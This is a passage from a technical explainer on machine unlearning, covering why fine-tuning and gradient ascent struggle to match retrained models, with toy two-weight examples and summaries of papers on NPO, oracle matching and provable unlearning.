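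For linear regression trained from zero weights, this definition agrees exactly with retraining, because gradient descent ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The agreement is less certain for deep networks, because ordinary training may not find the least complex fit and different random starts lead to different networks. A method could therefore meet the new definition but behave differently from typical retrained models, which are the standard in (ε, δ)-unlearning.

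*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses another definition of successful unlearning for classifiers. The definition is based on the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every training example correctly by a fixed margin. Long training tends towards weights that satisfy this problem's KKT conditions, a standard set of equations for candidate solutions. Unlearning succeeds if the new weights come close to satisfying the same equations for the retain set alone. The paper proves that gradient ascent with a suitable step size achieves this for networks with one hidden layer if the inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, which similar photographs would not be.

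Having many minima can also help unlearning. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) reports that overparameterisation improved results in evaluations based on the networks' performance. The two-weight model suggests why. A method that uses the forget set can change the second weight, which alters the prediction for the forgotten point without affecting the retained one. Fine-tuning on the retain set can't do this because its loss is the same for every value of that weight.

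### When does further training overwrite old memories?

Goel and colleagues hoped to use catastrophic forgetting for unlearning, but it usually happens while a network learns a new task. The network does badly on that task at first, so the gradients are large.

Fine-tuning can also remove the memory when the retained data conflict with the forgotten data. Suppose the two-weight model has a second retained point, with the same inputs as the forgotten point, (1, 1), but the label 1. No weights can fit both labels, so the original training ends at weights (1, 1), which predict 2 for both points. Fine-tuning on the two retained points then moves the weights to (1, 0), the same as the retrained model. With a step size of 0.01 on the average loss, the second weight halves in about 100 steps, without weight decay. In an overparameterised network, the forget and retain sets seldom conflict like this,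 because the original training has found weights that fit both.

The size of the loss also limits how fast the weights can move. If K is again the largest curvature of the loss, and the loss is never negative, then one step of gradient descent moves the weights by at most

η √(2K · L(θ; R))

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a similar limit on forgetting. At each step, the loss on old data can rise by at most an amount proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Suppose a new task starts with a loss of 1, while the retain set has a loss of 0.0001 after the original training. At the same learning rate, the limit on forgetting per step is then 100 times lower when fine-tuning on the retain set than on the new task.

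This also helps explain why longer training brings diminishing returns. *FOREVER* (2026) tracked the loss on earlier tasks while Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, trained on a series of new ones. Forgetting was about seven times faster early in training than later. Fine-tuning on retained data skips that early phase because the network has already learned the retain set.

Raising the learning rate can speed up forgetting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that lower rates during fine-tuning preserve more of what a language model learned in pretraining, and that models at sharply curved points of the loss surface forget more. The paper recommends the lowest rate that still gives good results on the new task, but unlearning calls for a higher one. A high enough rate can push the weights out of the region where retain-set loss is low, so that the loss rises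 and the gradients become larger again. The network then has to relearn part of the retain set, which uses some of the computation that unlearning was meant to save.

Networks can also forget individual examples during ordinary training. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, planted examples in the training data, removed them, and measured how long membership and extraction attacks could still detect them. In one test, they trained a speech-recognition network for 50,000 steps on data containing 20 copies of each planted phrase, then removed the phrases and kept training. After 10,000 steps without them, the phrases would have been about 330 times harder for an attacker to guess. After another 40,000 steps, they were only slightly easier to guess than phrases the network had never trained on.

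On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the speed of forgetting depended heavily on repetition. When Jagielski and colleagues had inserted the examples ten times, the attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%, but when they had inserted them once, it was below 70% after 200 steps. Hard examples also faded more slowly than easy ones. A network trained on a small data set has usually trained on each image dozens or hundreds of times, so it would probably be slow to forget a forget set drawn from that data.

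Jagielski and colleagues consider the size of the data set crucial, and they cite an earlier finding by Laura Graves and co-workers that continued training was too slow to make networks forget on small data sets. A network partway through a huge data set still has plenty to learn, so new batches keep changing its weights. The learning rate also mattered. Networks forgot examples inserted just before a tenfold cut in the rate more slowly than those inserted after it, because the steps after the cut were much smaller than the step that had stored the earlier examples. Ding and colleagues likewise fine-tuned at a rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate at which their original training began.

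### Forgetting that only hides a fact

Even when training on new data makes a network fail on old examples, the network may still contain the information. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on invented biographies in two groups, A and B. Each group had its own list of possible answers to each question, such as a list of home towns. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's lists.

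The model's recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. As the model learned them, its recall of A partly recovered, although the fine-tuning data contained no biographies from A. Recall of A then declined slowly. In a second experiment, the new people's answers came from both lists, and recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily instead of collapsing.

Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that all the old facts shared. The biographies use the same sentence patterns, so the model represents them in partly similar ways. In a simplified version of the model, the internal representation h of an old fact at first moves according to

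dh/dt ≈ −α · (average error signal from the new facts)

where α measures how much the facts' representations have in common. If all the new answers come from one list, their errors point in a similar direction and push every old fact towards that list. When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the language model's outputs, the collapse disappeared. Only the slow decline remained, which came from separate changes to individual facts.

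A similar collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Higher learning rates deepened the collapse in the smaller model, but the collapse was the reversible part of the forgetting. An engineer who raises the learning rate and tests the forget set soon afterwards could therefore mistake hidden information for deleted information.

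Deleting a whole class does not necessarily create the same conditions, even though all the retained labels come from the other classes, because the shift depends on the errors that the network makes on its new training data. A network that already classifies the retained images correctly makes almost none, so fine-tuning may not even hide the deleted class, as Ding and colleagues' 91.6% illustrates.

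### Many minima without non-convexity

Ding and colleagues prove that fine-tuning fails in linear regression because the loss on the retained data has more than one minimum and the original model is already at one of them. Linear regression's loss is convex, but non-convex losses can also lack a unique minimum.

Non-convexity can preserve an example's influence in another way. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a case with k-means, a method that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters. The data formed three groups, but the method was set to use two clusters, so it had to merge the middle group with its neighbours. A single outlier determined how the groups merged, and so which of several separate valleys the method settled into. Adding more data didn't reverse the choice, and an attack could detect with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been in the data.

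Deep networks have both flat directions and separate valleys, and the linear proofs can't show how much each contributes. An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues suggests that barriers between valleys aren't always the obstacle. They applied oracle matching to CIFAR-10 networks, using the forget set and part of the retain set. The networks came close to the retrained model's behaviour with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Gradient descent could therefore reach suitable weights near the original ones once the loss included the right targets for the forget set.

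## Why is it hard to know when to stop gradient ascent?

Gradient ascent should raise the loss on each forgotten example only to the level that a retrained model would have, but an operator who hasn't retrained doesn't know that level. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem and credit Hayes and colleagues with identifying it. The operator also can't wait for the loss to level off, because it has no maximum. For an image classifier, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 13.8 when p is one in a million.

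The right loss on the forgotten images is sometimes no higher than the current loss, because a network retrained without them can still recognise many of them from similar images in the retain set. Retraining can also slightly raise the loss on retained images that resemble forgotten ones, because the network has fewer similar images to learn from. A method that raises the loss on every forgotten image and on no retained image would not match retraining in either case.

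The target can also differ from one retrained model to the next. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) studies models that many devices train together without pooling their data. Several retrained models classified most of the forgotten examples correctly, but on some examples the predicted probabilities varied widely from model to model, so the target for those examples is a range of values.

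*FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities for individual images after SalUn, the form of random relabelling that concentrates on the most relevant weights, with those from a retrained network. When the forget set was a random 20% of CIFAR-100, SalUn generally gave the correct class a lower probability than the retrained network did, so it forgot too much even though it also trains on the retain set. When a few classes dominated the forget set, as they might in one user's data, the network typically forgot too little in those classes and too much in the rare ones.

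### Ascent in the two-weight model

In the earlier two-weight model, the forgotten point has the label 3, and the retrained model predicts 1 for it. At the original weights, (1, 2), the error on this point is zero, so the gradient is also zero and ascent doesn't change the weights. If the original training had stopped a little earlier, at (1, 1.9), the model would predict 2.9.

The loss on the forgotten point is (θ₁ + θ₂ − 3)². With a step size of 0.01, ascent changes each weight by 0.02 times the error. The prediction is the sum of the two weights, so the error grows by 4% a step:

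prediction after t steps = 3 − 0.1 × 1.04ᵗ

If training had stopped at (1, 2.1) instead, the minus sign would be a plus.

| Step | Prediction from (1, 1.9) | Prediction from (1, 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.90 | 3.10 |
| 50 | 2.29 | 3.71 |
| 77 | 0.95 | 5.05 |
| 100 | −2.05 | 8.05 |
| 150 | −32.9 | 38.9 |

From (1, 1.9), the prediction passes the retrained model's value at about step 77. The update rule doesn't change there, so ascent continues, and by step 100 the prediction is about −2. (By step 77, the prediction for the retained point has also fallen from 1 almost to 0.) From (1, 2.1), ascent moves the prediction in the wrong direction from the start.

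Knowing the retrained model's loss, which is 4, wouldn't be enough to stop the second run in the right place. The run also reaches that loss at about step 77, but with a prediction of 5 instead of 1. The operator would need to know the retrained model's output.

The right stopping time also depends on where the original training happened to stop. If training had stopped at (1, 1.99), the retrained model would be the same, but ascent would need about 136 steps to reach the same target because it would start from an error ten times smaller.

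### The model and the forget set don't determine the target

In the two-weight model, an operator can't calculate the target from the trained weights and the forgotten point alone, because the target also depends on the retained point. Suppose the retained point had inputs (0, 1) and label 2. The only weights that fit both points would still be (1, 2), but retraining from zero would now give (0, 2), which predicts 2 for the forgotten point instead of 1.

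Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a general version of this. One of their examples is a classifier that labels every number above a threshold as positive, with the threshold at the smallest positive example in the training data. The threshold is 3 whether the positive examples are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. Retraining without the 3 moves the threshold to 5 in the first case and to 8 in the second.

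Suppose that N data sets all produce the same model, but deleting the same examples from each and retraining gives N very different models. A method that receives only the original model and the forget set has to treat all N cases alike. Its output can't be likely to fall close to each of the N retrained models, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. Radić and colleagues show that, under a close relative of (ε, δ)-unlearning, ε must then be at least about log N for the method to return useful models. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no fixed ε works for all data sets.

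This theorem applies to pure gradient ascent, which uses only the forget set, but not to descent-ascent or SCRUB, which also use retained data. It also may not apply if the model stores more about its training data. For the threshold classifier, handling any m deletions requires storing on the order of m times as much information as ordinary training keeps. Deep networks memorise a great deal, so the theorem doesn't rule out that their weights contain enough information to work out the targets, but gradient ascent has no step for doing so.

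### Why one stopping time doesn't suit every image

Gradient ascent lowers the score of the correct class at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This factor is small for well-learned images, which is also why fine-tuning on them has so little effect. Ascent therefore starts slowly, speeds up as the network forgets the image, and doesn't slow down again.

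As a simplified example, suppose each image has its own weight, equal to its score s, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With a learning rate of 0.1, each step lowers s by 0.1 × (1 − p). An image starting at p = 0.999 takes about 9,950 steps to fall to 0.9, then only about 130 more to fall to 0.1. An image starting at p = 0.99 reaches 0.9 after about 920 steps. If ascent continues on both images until the first reaches 0.9, the second has a loss of nearly 900.

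In a real network, images share weights, so their losses can't diverge this freely, but they still change at different times. Georgiev and colleagues followed individual CIFAR-10 images while SCRUB unlearned a forget set. For each image, they fitted a bell curve to the outputs of retrained networks and calculated how likely the unlearned networks' average output was under that curve. This likelihood rises as the average output approaches the center of the curve, which is the target, and falls once it overshoots. For many forget-set images, the likelihood peaked partway through unlearning and then fell, but the peaks came at different times. At any single stopping time, some images would therefore be past their targets while others had not reached theirs.

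SCRUB+R, the version of SCRUB that goes back to an earlier saved copy of the model, does have a target error, the one measured on similar held-out images. But this is one number for the whole forget set, so the overall error can match it while the errors on individual images are far from their own targets.

In the PaLM 2 experiment, gradient ascent worked at different speeds on different kinds of text. After two passes, the losses on the random strings overlapped with those of models that had never seen the strings, which is why the attack briefly worked poorly. The losses then rose above those of the other models, which made the strings stand out again. The losses on the invented private facts were still slowly approaching their targets after ten passes.

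### An attempt to stop each example separately

Hayes and colleagues tried to solve the problem by giving each example its own stopping point. They used the 100 random strings and had models that had never trained on them, so they could calculate each string's average log probability in those models. This is information that an operator would normally lack. At each step of gradient ascent, they included a string only if its log probability was still above that average. They ended the run once more than half of the strings had dropped out. (One figure caption names fine-tuning on retained data instead, but that method uses no forget-set examples that could drop out.)

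U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, less often than with ordinary ascent but far above the 50% that would indicate success. Many strings kept becoming less probable after they had dropped out of the ascent. Hayes and colleagues think the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string, so ascent on the remaining strings also affected those that had already reached their targets.

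The strings had a lot in common, so this may be an unusually hard case. But any stopping rule has this weakness. Once an example is left out of the updates, its loss is no longer raised directly, but updates on other examples can still raise it past the target, and nothing then lowers it.

### Choosing the settings after seeing the score

Gradient ascent can look successful if the researcher picks the best run afterwards. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". Their example is the forget set of ten random CIFAR-10 images on which some runs worked. They tried all 35 combinations of seven learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.05, and five durations, from one to ten passes, running each combination on 100 networks.

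In plots of the average KLoM score over the course of unlearning, some runs came close to the retrained networks, but only at a suitable learning rate and only if they stopped at the right time. A run that goes from too little forgetting to too much can pass near the right amount on the way, so a large enough set of runs is likely to include one that stopped there. The good score shows that such a stopping point exists, but an operator can't find it without retrained networks to compare against.

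The operator also can't simply reuse settings that worked on another forget set, because for some influential images no run worked at all. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance how they will choose settings, or at least choose them without looking at the final measure, and report how much the result changes with the step size and stopping time. By that standard, a single good result is weak evidence for ascent unless the researcher also explains how an operator would have picked that run.

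### What happens when the targets are known

If missing targets are a main obstacle, supplying them should make unlearning much easier. Georgiev and colleagues tested this with oracle matching, the method from their ridge regression experiments that trains a model to reproduce the retrained model's outputs. For deep networks, it minimises

Σ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ_R)‖²

where f(x; θ) is the list of scores that the network gives to all the classes, θ_R is the retrained model, and the sum covers the forget set and a sample of retained images.

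In the two-weight model, the retrained model predicts 1 for both points, so the matching loss is

(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)²

It has a single minimum at (1, 0), the retrained weights. With a step size of 0.01, descent comes within 0.04 of them after 500 steps, whether it starts from (1, 1.9) or (1, 2.1). More steps only bring it closer, so the exact stopping time no longer matters.

The results were largely the same in deep networks. On both CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into 17 classes, oracle matching took less than 5% of the compute needed for full retraining. A network trained from scratch needed more than 60% of that compute to do as well on the forget set. SCRUB often overshot, but oracle matching rarely did. On 100 influential CIFAR-10 images, SCRUB gave reasonable results only within a range of learning rates spanning less than a factor of ten, while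 oracle matching tolerated a much wider range.

Matching also carried over to images outside the fine-tuning sample, so the network did more than memorize answers. A retained sample of about 4% of the training set was enough for this, as long as forget-set images made up a large enough share of each pass.

For these networks and forget sets, suitable weights do exist near the original ones, so the usual methods must fail for another reason. The experiment doesn't prove that missing targets are the only reason, because oracle matching differs from ascent in other ways. It also replaces the label of each retained image with a score for every class, which gives more information. In ridge regression, matching on the retained points alone made almost no progress, which suggests that the forget-set targets matter most, but ridge regression is a much simpler model.

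Oracle matching also leaves some errors. The networks still differed from retrained ones on the worst-scoring retained and validation images, most of all on the retained ones. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes some of the original network's overfitting to the retain set. Hidden traces of the forget set may also remain, because oracle matching leaves the weights close to the originals. Siddiqui and colleagues found that forgotten images came back most easily when the weights were close to the originals.

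Oracle matching requires the retrained model, so its purpose is to show how much good targets would help. Georgiev and colleagues then replace the retrained model's outputs with predictions of those outputs.

### A bounded loss for language models

Another approach keeps the forget-set loss but limits how hard it can push. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, adapted a method for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Their version, NPO, has only the worse answers, which are the texts to be forgotten. For a prompt and its forgotten answer, let r be the probability that the current model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

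(2/β) · (average of log(1 + r^β) over F)

where β is a positive constant that the user sets. Gradient ascent amounts to minimising the average of log r, which can fall forever. The NPO loss can't fall below zero.

The gradient shows how NPO slows down. For each example, it is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1, so w = 1 and NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. With a smaller β, w falls more slowly. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as probable, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

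Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression with forgotten inputs nearly at right angles to one another, the weights' distance from the original model after t steps grows in proportion to t under ascent and roughly in proportion to log t under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps moves the ascent model about ten times as far. The NPO model never stops moving either, but eventually each tenfold increase in steps adds only a roughly fixed distance.

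They also tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model was Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta language model with about 7 billion weights. The benchmark's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, and they treated a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

Zhang and colleagues report that the right time to stop gradient ascent varied from case to case without a discernible pattern. When the task was to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply, even with added training on the retain set. When the task was to forget 10 or 20, ascent never reached a forget quality of 0.05. NPO's forget quality instead levelled off after several passes. With 10 authors, only the NPO methods passed 0.05. With 20, only NPO combined with training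 on the retain set did so while keeping the model useful.

These large improvements make the exact stopping time matter much less. But NPO still has no target, because its loss compares the current model only with the original one. That loss is lowest when every forgotten answer has a probability of zero, whatever probability a retrained model would assign it.

Suppose the original model gives two answers it should forget a probability of 0.9 each. A retrained model would give the first 0.85, because it can infer that answer from other data, and the second 0.01. With β = 1, NPO's weight on the first answer is still 97% of its initial value when the probability reaches 0.85, so NPO continues past the target. The weight on the second answer has fallen to about 2% by the time its probability reaches 0.01, so NPO nearly stops at the target, but only because that target happens to be very low.

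TOFU contains few cases like the first answer. Its questions are about invented authors, so a retrained model has little basis for guessing the answers, and making those answers improbable usually brings a model closer to the retrained one. A retrained classifier, by contrast, still gets most of the removed cat photographs right. The forget-quality test also compares scores across the whole set of questions, so errors on individual questions can cancel out. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference.

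The comparison also relied on a retrained model, which an operator wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues needed it to find the pass where each method's forget quality peaked, and their main results show each method at that pass. Choosing the right pass matters less for NPO than for ascent because of the plateau, but NPO has other settings to choose. To forget half of the authors, the researchers had to give the retain-set loss five times the weight of the NPO loss, and to forget 90% of them, twelve times. With equal weights, forget quality for half of the authors was only about 0.001.

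## When does gradient ascent move the model away from the retrained one?

In the two-weight model, gradient ascent damages the retained prediction even if the operator stops exactly when the forgotten point's prediction matches the retrained model's. The weights (1, 1.9) predict 1 for the retained point and 2.9 for the forgotten one, while the retrained model predicts 1 for both. Because the forgotten point has inputs (1, 1), every ascent step changes both weights by the same amount. By the time its prediction has fallen from 2.9 to 1, each weight has lost 0.95. The weights are then (0.05, 0.95), and the retained prediction has dropped from 1 to 0.05.

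Descent on the retained point repairs this, but it can change only the first weight. It moves the weights to (1, 0.95), which raises the forgotten prediction to 1.95, halfway back to its original value. A second round of ascent and descent would bring it to 1.475, and a third to about 1.24. Alternating ascent and descent would eventually reach the retrained model if the operator stopped every round of ascent at exactly the right prediction.

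The two kinds of step interfere because the inputs overlap. A small descent step of size η on the retained data changes the forget-set loss by about

−η ∇L(θ; R) · ∇L(θ; F)

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, repairing the model also restores some of what it had forgotten. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), the same dot product determines the least that performance on retained data must drop for a given amount of forgetting. At weights (0.05, 0.95), the gradients are (−1.9, 0) and (−4, −4), and their dot product is 7.6. If the two points had inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the dot product would be zero for any weights, and neither kind of step would affect the other point.

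### Random forget sets

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that ascent fails because it ignores this kind of dependence between the forget and retain sets. They begin with random forget sets, where the dependence is easy to see because both sets are samples from the same source. A retrained model should then score about as well on the forget set as on new data. With 1,000 examples, their bound from earlier leaves at most a 1.4% chance of a five-point gap. If ascent pushes accuracy on the forget set far below the retrained model's, it has either damaged the model on new images too or made the forgotten images distinguishable from new ones.

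Mavrothalassitis and colleagues conclude that lowering the score on a random forget set inevitably harms the model, which is slightly more than the bound establishes. An overfitted network starts with nearly 100% accuracy on the forget set, and retraining would lower this to its accuracy on new images. The bound shows that the right amount of damage is small, but not that the first ascent steps move the model away from the retrained one.

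### When the original model is already right

A logistic model with one weight shows that ascent can go wrong from the first step. To get exact solutions, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues replace the logistic loss with the similar function exp(−ywx), where x is the input, y is the label (1 or −1) and w is the weight. Suppose that all positive examples have x = 1 and all negative ones have x = −1. Then yx = 1 for every example, so each has the same loss, e^(−w), and so does the average over any subset. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, the original training and the retraining both minimise

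e^(−w) + (λ/2) w²

With λ = 0.1, the minimum is at w ≈ 1.75. Deleting examples doesn't move the minimum, so the original model is already the retrained model.

Descent-ascent with equal weight on the two average losses minimises

e^(−w) − e^(−w) + (λ/2) w²

The losses cancel and only the penalty remains, so the weight moves toward 0, where the model can't distinguish the classes. Stopping early limits the damage, but it is best not to run descent-ascent at all. A weaker penalty increases the distance between the retrained weight and 0. With λ = 0.001, the retrained weight is about 5.25, while descent-ascent still moves the weight toward 0.

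The general version of this result has two conditions. First, the examples fall into groups that use separate input coordinates, so examples from different groups are at right angles. Second, the label times the coordinate equals 1 for every example in a group, as above. Let r be the number of forgotten examples in a group divided by the number of retained ones, and let |D| be the size of the full training set. Retraining and descent-ascent move the group's weight in opposite directions if

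|F|² / (|R| (|F| + |D|)) ≤ r ≤ |F| / |R|

At the limits, one of them may leave the weight unchanged. At or below the upper limit, the group loses no larger a share of its examples than the whole data set does. It then makes up at least as large a share of the retained data as it did of the original data, so retraining keeps or raises its weight, while ascent lowers it.

For example, take 1,000 examples in two groups of 500, with λ = 0.1, and delete 20 from the first group and 80 from the second. The limits on r are then 0.010 and 0.111. The formulas give these weights:

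| Group | r | Original | Retrained | Descent-ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 20 deleted | 0.042 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Second, 80 deleted | 0.190 | 1.33 | 1.29 | falls without limit |

In the first group, descent-ascent moves away from the retrained weight immediately. In the second, it starts in the right direction but continues past 1.29, so the problem is when to stop. The second pattern applies when the whole forget set comes from a single group, because r then exceeds the upper limit unless that group is the entire data set. Descent-ascent therefore starts in the wrong direction mainly when the forget set resembles the rest of the data.

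Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also let two groups overlap partially, with retained inputs (1, c) and forgotten inputs (c, 1). When c = 0, the groups are at right angles, so retraining lowers the prediction for the forgotten group to zero, and ascent at least starts in that direction. When c = 1, the groups are identical and the one-weight result applies. For values in between, the equations have no exact solution, but numerical calculations show that descent-ascent moves the predictions for both groups away from the retrained ones over a wide range of forget-set sizes.

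The balance between the two losses matters as well. With 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, equal weight on the averages makes each forgotten example count nine times as much as a retained one. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, analyse this balance in a two-layer image network. One patch of each image contains a pattern that reveals the label, and the other patches contain noise. Descent on the retained images strengthens the network's response to the pattern, while ascent on the forgotten images weakens it. They prove that training still succeeds if the weight on the retain-set loss, β, satisfies

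β ≥ |R| / (|F| + |R|)

and that the network also does well on new images if the pattern is strong enough relative to the noise. With 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples, the threshold is 0.9. At that value, each forgotten example counts exactly as much as a retained one, but with a minus sign. In the one-weight model, giving the forget-set loss a ninth of the weight of the retain-set loss makes descent-ascent head for about 1.67 instead of 0. That is still the wrong direction from 1.75, but the error is small. Tang and Khanna's guarantee concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that the network ends close to a retrained one.

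### A local minimum that fine-tuning can't leave

In the logistic model, an operator could undo the damage by fine-tuning on the retained data, because the penalty makes the retain-set loss strongly convex. A non-convex loss doesn't guarantee this. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a model that has two weights, a and b, and the output

σ(ax + bx²), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 + z)/2))

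They train it with squared error and a ridge penalty of 0.1 on 14 points at four positions:

| Position x | Label | Number of points |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | negative | 5 |
| 1 | positive | 4 |
| 3 | negative | 1 |
| 4 | positive | 4 |

The original model classifies 13 points correctly and misclassifies the single negative point at 3. Someone then asks the operator to forget two of the four points at 4. Retraining on the other 12 points hardly changes the model, which still gets only the point at 3 wrong.

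In descent-ascent, the two forgotten points at 4 push the weights in exactly the opposite direction to the two retained points there, so all four cancel and the model trains as if there were nothing at 4. It then shifts its boundary to classify the point at 3 correctly. The model now gets all ten points that still affect the training right but the two retained points at 4 wrong, so it classifies 10 of the 12 retained points correctly instead of 11.

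Fine-tuning on the retained data doesn't bring the old boundary back. The new model's output at 4 is close to zero, where the sigmoid σ is almost flat. The two retained points at 4 therefore have a large error but almost no gradient, so they barely affect the weights. The model is stuck in a local minimum of the retain-set loss because that loss is non-convex. With a convex loss, fine-tuning on the retained points would have moved the model back.

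This example gives forgotten and retained points equal weight, so Tang and Khanna's threshold doesn't prevent the failure. A different weighting would avoid the failure on this data set, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that a similar example exists for any weighting. For instance, if ascent steps are twice as large as descent steps, the same cancellation occurs with one forgotten and two retained points at 4.

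A hand-built model with two weights can't show how often this happens in deep networks. Siddiqui and colleagues found no loss barrier between the original network and the one that SCRUB produced, so pushing a network away from its old predictions doesn't always move it to a different valley of the loss.

### When a single ascent step succeeds

There is also a proof that ascent can work very well. Odelia Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi show in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that one ascent step of the right size is enough for certain models and data. As mentioned earlier, they rely on the fact that long training turns the weights towards a candidate solution of a margin problem. If f(x; θ) is the model's output, the problem is:

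minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

At such a point, the weights are a sum with one term for each training example:

θ = Σᵢ cᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ)

No coefficient cᵢ is negative, and cᵢ is above zero only if yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) is exactly 1.

Their measure of success, (ε, δ, τ)-successful unlearning, requires that whichever example the operator deletes, some weights θ̃ approximately satisfy these conditions for the remaining data. The error in the sum can be at most ε, and cᵢ(yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ̃) − 1) can be at most δ for each remaining example. The unlearned weights must also point in almost the same direction as θ̃, with a cosine similarity of at least 1 − τ. A model trained long enough on the retained data meets this standard, so failing it shows that unlearning has failed. Meeting it is weaker evidence of success, because a nonlinear network can have many candidate solutions.

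For a linear model, the gradient of the output is the input, so the weights are Σ cᵢyᵢxᵢ. The ascent direction for example l is a multiple of −y_l x_l. With a step size of −c_l/ℓ′, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at that example, one step subtracts c_l y_l x_l and leaves every other term unchanged. If the inputs are nearly orthogonal, removing this term barely changes the model's outputs on the other examples, and retraining would barely change their coefficients. The new weights therefore point in almost the same direction as the retrained ones.

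A two-layer network is harder to analyse because its hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs. Even a small step can switch some of them on or off. Melamed and colleagues prove that a small correction to the weights would restore the original pattern, which means that the unlearned network is close to one that satisfies the conditions. They assume that the inputs have squared lengths between 0.9 and 1.1, and that for m examples and n hidden units

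|xᵢ · xⱼ| ≤ κ/(4mn), with κ ≤ 0.01

τ is then 82κ/m, so with 1,000 examples the cosine similarity is above 0.999. The result extends to several deletions at once, with a separate step size for each example. For data drawn from two clusters with opposite labels, the unlearned network also provably still classifies new points well.

The problem of missing targets doesn't arise in this setting, because when the inputs are nearly at right angles, a retrained linear model's output on the forgotten example is close to zero, whatever the other examples are. The coefficient c_l is close to 1/‖x_l‖², so the operator can estimate the step size from the model and the forgotten example alone. This is compatible with Radić and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which relies on retained data sets that lead to very different retrained models.

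However, the right step size can be far from an ordinary learning rate. Suppose a linear model has inputs of length 1 and the logistic loss, and training has scaled up its weights until the output on the forgotten example is 10. The step size must then be about 220,000, or about 660,000 if the output is 11. In an experiment on ten points with 1,000 coordinates each, Melamed and colleagues found that steps far from the predicted size satisfied the conditions less well.

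The assumption about the inputs is also extremely strict. With ten examples and 100 hidden units, no dot product can exceed 0.0000025. The bound that Melamed and colleagues use for random data implies that the inputs would need about 200 trillion coordinates to meet this condition with reasonable certainty. The step size from the theory was still useful with 1,000 coordinates, so the true requirement is probably much looser.

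### Why the two results don't contradict each other

Duplicate examples show what happens when the inputs aren't at right angles. In the one-weight model with yx = 1 for every example, the solution of the margin problem is w = 1, and the coefficients can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Subtracting the forgotten example's term changes almost nothing if its coefficient is 0.001, but leaves a weight of zero if its coefficient is 1. Retraining gives w = 1 in both cases, because the coefficients of the remaining examples increase to make up for the missing one. Ascent can't make this adjustment. When the inputs are at right angles, no adjustment is needed, because no other example could supply the missing term.

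The two papers also measure success differently. Melamed and colleagues use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the weight vector. With a single weight, all positive values point in the same direction, so shrinking the weight from 1.75 to 0.2 would be perfect by their criterion but serious damage by the standard of Mavrothalassitis and colleagues.

A formula for linear regression separates the effects of overlap from those of overshooting. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, consider the model that minimises the retain-set loss plus a ridge penalty, minus ρ times the forget-set loss. They divide both losses by n, the total number of examples. With one forgotten example, its prediction for any input x differs from the retrained model's by

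(ρ/n) · k(x) · e / (1 − (ρ/n) · k_F)

Here e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. The factor k(x) measures how much x overlaps with the forgotten input, giving more weight to directions in which the retain-set loss is flat. The quantity k_F is the forgotten input's overlap with itself.

If the forgotten input is at right angles to every retained one, k(x) is zero for all the retained inputs, and the model's predictions on them match the retrained model's exactly. But k_F is still positive, so the forgotten prediction misses its target unless e = 0, which requires a well-chosen step or stopping point.

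Flat directions are dangerous because of the denominator. If (ρ/n) · k_F reaches 1, the combined loss has no minimum. In the original two-weight model with a penalty of 0.01, this happens when ρ is about 0.02, so the forget-set loss must have less than about 2% of the weight of the retain-set loss for a minimum to exist.

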